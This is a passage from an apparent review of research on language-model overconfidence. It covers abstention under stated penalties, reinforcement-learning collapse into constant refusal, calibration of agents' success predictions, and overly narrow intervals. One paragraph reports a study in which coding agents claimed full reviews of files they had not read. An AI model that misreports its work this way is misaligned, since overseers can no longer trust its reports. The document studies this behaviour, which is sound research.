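In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their earlier work on hallucination, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models that were at the frontier in early 2026. They gave each model the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, along with a threshold and the credit for abstaining. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

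Stating the rule helped when a wrong answer cost 1 point:

| Average score, penalty of 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not stated | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Penalty stated | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Stated, with a consistency check | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The answers they gave were therefore right less than 75% of the time at a penalty of 3 and less than 90% of the time at a penalty of 9.

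For the consistency check, the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The check raised scores at every stated penalty. When the prompt stated no rule, the check lowered accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. But a model could also score below zero because it estimates its chances reasonably well but doesn't apply the threshold to that estimate. Moon designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using 12 checkpoints from the OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 lineages. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with or without an extra instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

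| Average share of 500 questions declined | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

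Abstention had little room to rise, with 93% of questions already declined, but it also did not rise without the line. In four other models, which declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, it rose by at most 3.4 points. Other changes in wording had larger effects. Abstention was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and simply said to answer "I don't know" when unsure. It was 9% when the prompt kept the 0.75 threshold but asked for a reply of a few words.

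Without the extra line, checkpoints were also inconsistent on individual questions. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a checkpoint declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one. A model that followed the rule with a fixed estimate of its chances would never do this. With the line, such reversals were rare, so a model that constantly abstained could in principle have been following the rule while giving nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Those estimates would be far too low. Moon had a separate program apply the threshold to each model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, this program answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

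Moon tested directly whether models use the threshold by showing each model its own answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds it at 0.9. The average score on Moon's index of responsiveness was 0.037, where 1 means that the model follows the rule exactly and 0 means that the threshold has no effect. Two of the lineages, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, relied about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the stated probability, which weakens the test for them. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability but still barely responded to the threshold.

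Qwen3-14B did much better on this test, at 0.46, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only about 3 points. A model can therefore apply a threshold to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own answers. Kalai and colleagues did not give their frontier models the probability, so the models' negative scores could come from poor estimates, poor use of the estimates, or both.

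Frontier models do not always respond to stated penalties either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 of them on grade-school math, medical exams and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers. Abstention stayed near zero throughout, typically below 1%, while error rates stayed above 10%. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly averages −9.1 points per question, whereas declining every question would score 0. The results may differ from those on SimpleQA because SimpleQA consists of obscure facts, and models may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than a mistake in their own reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

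### Training under a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues blame this indifference on RLVR's incentive to guess, so they added a penalty for wrong answers to the reward. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of several penalties from 0 to 20. The training data were 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

The copy with no penalty answered almost everything and was right 84% of the time. The copy with a penalty of 1 declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and was right on about 95% of those it answered. With a penalty of 10, the copy was right on over 99% of the puzzles it answered. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering.

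Training seems to have made the model with a penalty of 1 too cautious, since its reward favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. On a single attempt, it got 77.5% of the puzzles right and declined 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times and took the first answer, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. The model therefore answered another 19% of the puzzles and got 15% right, a success rate of 79% on those it had first declined. That rate could overstate its chance of being right on the first attempt, because it may have answered on the attempts when its reasoning went well.

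On competition math, the trade was closer to what the reward calls for. These are results for copies of Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Compared with the unpenalised copy, a penalty of 1 reduced right answers by one point and wrong answers by five. A penalty of 10 reduced right answers by 26 points and wrong answers by 9. If the copies would otherwise have given the same answers, about three-quarters of those withheld under the larger penalty were right. This is below the 91% accuracy at which answering breaks even under that penalty, so withholding them was correct on average.

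### How training can end in constant silence

The collapse at a penalty of 20 was not simply a matter of the model following its incentives, because even a strict rule favours answering the easiest puzzles. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation based on how the model learns. In their simplified model, the probability of answering is σ(*v*), where *v* is an adjustable number and σ is the logistic function. If *m* is the average reward for answering and *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, training pushes *v* by

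σ(*v*)·(1 − σ(*v*)) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

The second term in the brackets comes from the KL penalty. When the model almost never answers, the factor in front of them is close to zero, so it weakens the reward and the KL penalty's pull back towards answering equally.

Suppose the model starts by answering 88% of questions and loses 1 point per answer on average, and β is 0.01. Always declining raises the average score by 0.88 points per question, while the KL penalty is only 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or 0.02 points. The two terms in the brackets don't balance until *v* has fallen by 100, and by then the model in practice never answers.

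Questions share parameters in a neural network, so a general shift towards "I don't know" also makes the model abstain on questions it can answer. The average reward still rises from −0.88 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. If every question had its own *v*, the model would keep answering the questions on which *m* is positive.

This collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average. The logic puzzle results roughly fit that condition. A model that always answers and is right 84% of the time would average about −2.4 points at a penalty of 20, −0.8 at a penalty of 10, and about zero at a penalty of 5. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 collapsed. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. The copies trained with smaller penalties learned to decline selectively.

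GRPO can add another problem because it usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a question. If the model answers in one of eight responses and declines in the other seven, the scaled reward for the answer is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty was. Once answers become this rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this scaling, so the scaling can't explain the collapse they observed.

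Che and colleagues report that within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again, as their theory predicts. Their proofs do not cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters produce both the decision whether to answer and the answer itself.

As a remedy, they suggest training the model to always answer and state its confidence, rewarding both correctness and calibration, and applying the threshold only after training. Since the model states a confidence every time, the learning signal doesn't fade. This is essentially Damani and colleagues' reward with a threshold added. It may reduce performance somewhat. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model of that type with their own on math, their own scored higher whenever wrong answers were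 penalized.

### Training one model to follow any threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if the harm from an error varies from one user to the next. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on math problems with penalties between 0 and 10, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better, so the model trained on varying penalties may have learned little more than how to respond to the average penalty.

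In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math with proper scoring rules. On SimpleQA, which was outside its training, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Despite this good calibration, its decisions did not respond to a threshold in the prompt, according to Moon.

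Moon tried supervised fine-tuning instead, with no penalty or reward. The training examples showed OLMo 3 the decision the rule implied, which was to answer if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold and otherwise say "I don't know". The examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training examples. At 0.75, also absent from them, it answered 1% and did no better than a model that always abstains.

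Even this caution depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 0.75 threshold increased from 1% to at least 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same instruction still removed its caution.

The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on OLMo 3. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, Qwen's average score rose from −0.054 to +0.088, although this was one training run tested on 500 questions. The training examples may explain part of the difference between the models. At the 0.9 threshold, 29% of Qwen's examples called for an answer rather than a refusal, compared with 3% of OLMo 3's.

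In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate "selector", a second trained copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. A program shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

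| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence, recalibrated | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.043 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the recalibrated confidence filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, no method did better than always abstaining. Calibration learned on one dataset did not transfer well enough to the other. Moon found the same problem when moving a recalibrated threshold between datasets.

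Reinforcement learning removed most of the losses seen with prompting alone, mainly by making the model answer less often. The differences between its four variants were inconclusive, and their direction changed between training runs. The comparison with the selector is also uneven, because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning variants on 504.

The trained models again responded little to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by 2.0 points in the variant whose reward used the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points in a matched variant whose reward did not depend on it. One obstacle, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the threshold has no effect on training until the model declines to answer at least some of the time. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for other responses to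 the same question. If all eight responses are answers and half are right, a right answer scores about half a point above the average and a wrong one half a point below it, whatever the threshold.

### The circuit behind answering or abstaining

Some models fail to abstain even though their internal activity contains evidence that they should. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the problem was recognising questions with no available answer, such as one about a passage that lacks the necessary fact.

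The researchers compared the model's scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure", just before it wrote its first word. The difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the scores favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

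To find which parts of the model promoted answering or abstaining, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each MLP (a block that processes information at each word). They tuned the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all closed. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promoted answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promoted abstaining. The two groups made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

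Strengthening the abstaining parts by up to three times reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. This mostly traded one error for the other, as a general instruction to abstain would. A small classifier based on the activity of all the identified parts made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the model itself and cut wrongful abstentions to 13%. The model therefore doesn't use all the available information when deciding whether to answer.

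The account of two opposing groups is probably too simple. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than from answering to abstaining. The researchers attribute this to these parts also helping the model tell the two kinds of question apart. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which most of the penalties above target. It also did not compare training stages, so it can't show which objective produced the circuit.

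### Abstention in commercial models

Two OpenAI models show how much abstention can differ between commercial systems. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, ran both on SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
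| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave wrong answers almost four times as often. GPT-5-mini also chose well when to abstain. When it was free to abstain, 43% of its answers were right. Telling it never to abstain made it answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about 6 of those right, or about 9%. Still, 57% of the answers it gave when free to abstain were wrong, so it would score below zero even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

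The four frontier models also differed in how often they declined to answer when no penalty was stated. Their published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the questions, compared with 7% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These figures describe finished models, and the paper does not explain what training produced them. It cites two documents that describe the companies' stated goals. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report that accompanied the model's release, uses a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

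### Abstention and the three kinds of overconfidence

A rise in abstention does not by itself mean that a model has become less confident in its answers. Adding one line raised abstention in Moon's checkpoints from 20% to 91% without changing their weights. When a model's remaining answers are more accurate, as with GPT-5-mini, its decisions about when to abstain must contain some information about which answers are right, but they still don't show how confident the model is in those answers.

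Abstention can make overestimation worse. The model from the first example gets 50 questions right if it answers all 100. If it predicts that it will get 60 right, it overestimates its score by 10. If training then teaches it to decline the 60 questions it finds hardest, it answers 40 and gets 36 right. If it still predicts 60, it now overestimates its score by 24, even though the accuracy of its answers has risen from 50% to 90%.

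Abstention can hide overprecision when a model gives numerical intervals. In the earlier example, only 12 of a model's 20 intervals at 90% confidence contained the truth. If the model learns to decline five of the eight questions it missed, its hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, although none of its intervals has become wider.

Overplacement depends on how others perform, which no penalty takes into account. A model can also learn to abstain without learning anything about itself. Moon trained one copy of OLMo 3 on decisions to answer or abstain based on its own chances of being right, and another on decisions based on a different model's chances. There was no clear difference in how well the two copies chose which questions to answer, so OLMo 3 had apparently learned which questions are hard for models in general. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own chances worked slightly better,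 so some of what it learned was about itself.

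## Tests of predicted success and of numerical intervals

Two kinds of test come closer to separating overestimation from overprecision. To test for overestimation, researchers ask a model for its chance of completing each of many tasks before it starts, then compare the average estimate with the actual success rate. A predicted chance of winning a debate is a less clear test because it also depends on the opponent. To test for overprecision, researchers ask for an interval around a number. None of the studies below did both for the same quantity, for example by asking a model for a 90% interval around its own test score.

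### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate prompts. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

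In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting every contract, or none, would therefore break even on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

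By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish, to some extent, tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but it had been accepting too many contracts to benefit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted success more than half of the time.

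Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their predictions, so the losses came mainly from predictions that were too high. This is compatible with Moon's finding that models barely respond to a stated threshold, because every contract in Barkan's test had the same stakes. The break-even chance was always 50%, so the models never had to adjust to a different one.

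### Estimates during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better once they have started work. They gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running a command or editing a file. After each action, the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of eventual success.

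Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks that they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

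*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of the model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change with either an ordinary prompt or instructions to look for bugs.

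| | Actual success | Overestimate before the task | After, ordinary review | After, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 |

The paper's headline gap of 55 points comes from Gemini's ordinary reviews, which gave an average chance of 77% to changes that worked 22% of the time. Gemini's error was larger before the task, when it predicted 99% success on average. The earlier estimate is also a better measure of overestimation, because asking whether an existing solution works is much like asking for confidence in a single answer. That kind of question cannot separate overestimation from overprecision.

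Seeing the solution did not help the models pick out the failures. AUROC fell slightly for all three models, from between 0.53 and 0.64 before the task to between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, although 100 tasks are too few to establish that the drop is real.

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on changes that worked and 12 points on those that failed, so the new prompt made GPT more pessimistic without making it better at finding failures. A simple correction fitted to GPT's ordinary reviews lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas searching for bugs lowered it only to 0.30. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed changes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8 respectively. This suggests that those reviewers found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

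Estimates made partway through the work show that an average can be misleading. A quarter of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 58% on average. This fell to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, when it was 10 points below the actual success rate. Over the same period its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so the estimates were becoming less informative even though their average must at some point have matched the success rate almost exactly. The Sonnet models in the earlier study had become more confident as they worked, but that study used different tasks and models, and its models were rating their own work in progress.

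Other measures of uncertainty have a similar problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) follows three types of uncertainty score through long research tasks and reports that early scores do not predict failure. A score that detects failure at the end of a task may therefore be useless for deciding whether to stop the task early.

A model's report that it has finished a task may not be an estimate of success. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 coding agents to review sets of files and compared their reports with records of their actions. In 68% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80% of those runs, its report claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Counting such reports as predictions would confuse overestimation with misreporting.

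### Training an agent to predict its own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded predictions about the outcome of a whole task, whereas most of the training experiments in earlier sections rewarded confidence in a single answer. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its main environment was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the chore.

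Hathidara trained the agent with GRPO, using six attempts at each chore. The target for every step was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A step with stated confidence *c* and target *Y* earned 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², in addition to the reward for completing the chore. This is the squared-error rule that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. Hathidara tried four versions, each with a small extra term to spread out the stated confidences, and compared them with a control that only rewarded the agent for writing its confidence in the right format.

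Such an agent is harder to test because failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 20. A predictor that knows only the step number, and always gives later steps a lower chance of success, would have an AUROC of 0.875 on these 25 steps, because most of the failed attempt's steps come later than any step of the successful one. In Hathidara's tests of the untrained agent, the successful 20% of attempts contained under 6% of the steps, so failed attempts were about four times as long. The step-number predictor therefore serves as a baseline.

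| | Untrained agent | Format reward only | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Average stated chance, first three steps | 48% | 48% | 10–19% |
| AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742–0.799 |
| AUROC of step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.827–0.845 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |

Over all steps, the baseline beat every version of the agent. At the first step, however, every attempt has the same step number, so the baseline does no better than chance (an AUROC of exactly 0.5). The trained agents reached 0.64 to 0.70 there, so they had learned something about success that the length of an attempt can't explain.

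They had mostly learned which chores were too hard for them. When Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same chore, training brought no detectable improvement in telling them apart. In TextWorld, another text game, the trained agent got better at telling such attempts apart in the first few steps. But it had also become more reliable at writing a confidence figure, and the control run could not separate the two effects.

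Training also reduced the agent's overestimation. In the first three steps, the untrained agent expected to succeed about 28 points more often than it did. Two of the rewards almost eliminated this gap, and the other two left the agent underestimating its success by about 8 and 10 points. This is direct evidence that a training objective can change overestimation, although it comes from one small model trained once with each reward.

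Calibration error fell too, from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 over all steps. But an agent that stated 6% at every step would have had a calibration error close to zero, and Hathidara acknowledges that much of the drop came from learning this overall rate. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, which is a better sign of useful confidence.

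### Intervals that are too narrow

On FermiEval, a test of rough estimation questions, 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues also asked for other levels of certainty, but coverage hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

To explain this, they suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of the range of possible answers. If the slice holds a share β of the total probability, an interval with a stated level of 1 − α covers only (1 − α)β. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, and it could not exceed 65% at any level. The results roughly fit this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the model wrote similar intervals whatever level it was asked for.

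The same model's token probabilities gave much better intervals. Each answer was a power of ten, so Epstein and colleagues could read the probability of each possible exponent and add the most likely ones until their total probability reached the desired level. Coverage was 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. This fits the theory, because log loss scores the probabilities of numbers but not the intervals a model writes out. However, GPT-4o-mini is a chat model that was trained further after pretraining, so the better intervals can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

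Newer models did worse on a different set of questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 43% coverage for Claude Opus and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

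Hobor and colleagues also varied how much reasoning nine of the models did before answering. More reasoning produced wider intervals, but neither accuracy nor coverage improved consistently. The settings are difficult to compare because some models answered more questions at higher settings, including harder ones they had left unanswered at lower settings.

Many of these intervals missed the true value because the estimates were far off. On questions from a US health survey, the median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A well-calibrated model would have given much wider intervals to allow for errors of that size.

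The most recent results come from agents that had data to analyse. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated datasets with known true effects and gave them to 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. On both of the paper's exams, the models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true effect but was too narrow to contain it.

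This is a clear case of overprecision, because the estimates were good and only the certainty was excessive. It affected even the strongest models. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra had the best record on questions with a right-or-wrong answer but came fourth overall because of its poor intervals. The cause may differ from that in FermiEval. These agents could calculate their intervals with code, and a calculation that ignored measurement noise would give intervals that were too narrow.

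### Conformal correction

Both Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues repaired the intervals after the models had produced them, using conformal correction, which widens a model's future intervals by an amount based on its past misses.

Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for its scores on nine tests. For each test, we record how far the actual score fell outside the interval, using a negative number if it fell inside:

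−6, −4, −3, −1, 2, 5, 7, 9, 14

Only four of the nine intervals contained the score. To get 80% coverage, we multiply 0.8 by one more than the number of tests, rounding up if necessary. This gives 8, so we take the eighth value in the list, which is 9, and extend every future interval by 9 points at each end. For example, an interval of 72 to 88 becomes 63 to 97.

If the new tests come from the same mix as the old ones, then on average at least 80% of the widened intervals will contain the actual score. The guarantee doesn't apply to each type of test separately, so coverage could be 95% on easy tests and 65% on hard ones.

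Because some answers are percentages and others are salaries, Hobor and colleagues widened new intervals in proportion to their own width rather than by a fixed amount. They set the proportion using past errors, each divided by the width of its interval. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning setting and dataset. In FermiEval, the correction lowered the average Winkler score at the 99% level from 293 to 119, so the gain in coverage clearly outweighed the extra width.

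Neither method changes the model, so it would write the same narrow interval if asked the same question again, and the correction would have to widen it again. How well the correction works also depends on how closely new questions resemble the ones used to fit it. If a developer fits it to rough estimates and then applies it to health statistics, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Hard and easy questions

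Whether a model looks overconfident also depends on how hard the test is. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, as they did in Moore and Healy's quizzes. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Overall, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

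Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and guesses the age at which they will die. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. This reverses the usual interval test, since the researchers choose the width of the interval and the model gives the probability.

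| | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The same models were therefore overprecise by about 25 points on the hardest version of the task and underprecise by about 11 on the easiest. Michael and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Moore and Healy's, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so falls less than accuracy when a task gets harder.

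They summarise the effect as a slope, the number of points by which overconfidence rises when the best achievable probability falls by one point. A slope of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it hardly adjusts. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3's slope was almost exactly 1.

Sun and colleagues found a related pattern in older models. On their reasoning problems, when GPT-4o or o1 was 10 points less confident, its accuracy was about 25 points lower. For people answering the same kind of problem, the same drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of only about 5 points.

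The hard-easy effect can easily be mistaken for an effect of training. Suppose a model's average confidence is always 40% plus half its accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| After training, same test | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| After training, easier test | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| After training, harder test | 40% | 60% | 20 |

Training made the model better at the problems in the first test but did not change the link between its confidence and its accuracy. On the harder test, the model is as overconfident as it was before training. A developer who used only the first test would wrongly conclude that training had fixed the overconfidence.

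The same caution applies to the coding studies. Kaddour and colleagues used tasks on which their models succeeded 22% to 35% of the time, which left far more room for overestimation than underestimation. The models badly overestimated themselves on these hard software tasks, but they might underestimate themselves on easy ones.

One safeguard is to test at several levels of difficulty and compare models where their accuracy is equal. LifeEval nearly equalizes accuracy automatically, because even the most skilled model cannot raise the average probability above 57%. All but one of the models scored between 53% and 55%, so differences in overconfidence among those models come almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

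### What finished models reveal about training

Tests of finished models can show whether a problem persists after all of a company's training. Narrow intervals do, since they appear even in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Such tests can also show that models have improved in one respect but not another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones.

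These tests can't show which training stage caused the decline in overestimation among Claude models. It could have come from different pretraining data, different preference judgements or a reward for calibration.

DeepSeek's two models in LifeEval allow a slightly closer comparison, because the company built both from the same base model. The chat model, V3, was overconfident by about 10 points and had a slope of 0.78. R1, which went through extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, was overconfident by about 3 points and had a slope of 0.05. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding only correct answers must make stated confidence worse. But R1 also reasons at length before it answers, which may explain its lower overconfidence. Testing R1 with its reasoning cut short would help separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of training.

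## Tests of how models rank themselves against others

Measuring overplacement requires four numbers: a model's predictions of its own score and of the others' scores, and the two actual scores. Training objectives don't include the performance of others, and almost no study of trained models has collected all four numbers. Most tests measure something related, such as a model's estimate of its chance of winning a debate or its judgement about whose answer is better.

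### Debates

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the model stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. Different models faced each other in one condition, and each model faced an identical copy of itself in the other three. In two of those three, the stated chances stayed private.

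| Average stated chance of winning | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates where both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told the odds are even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, stated chances visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

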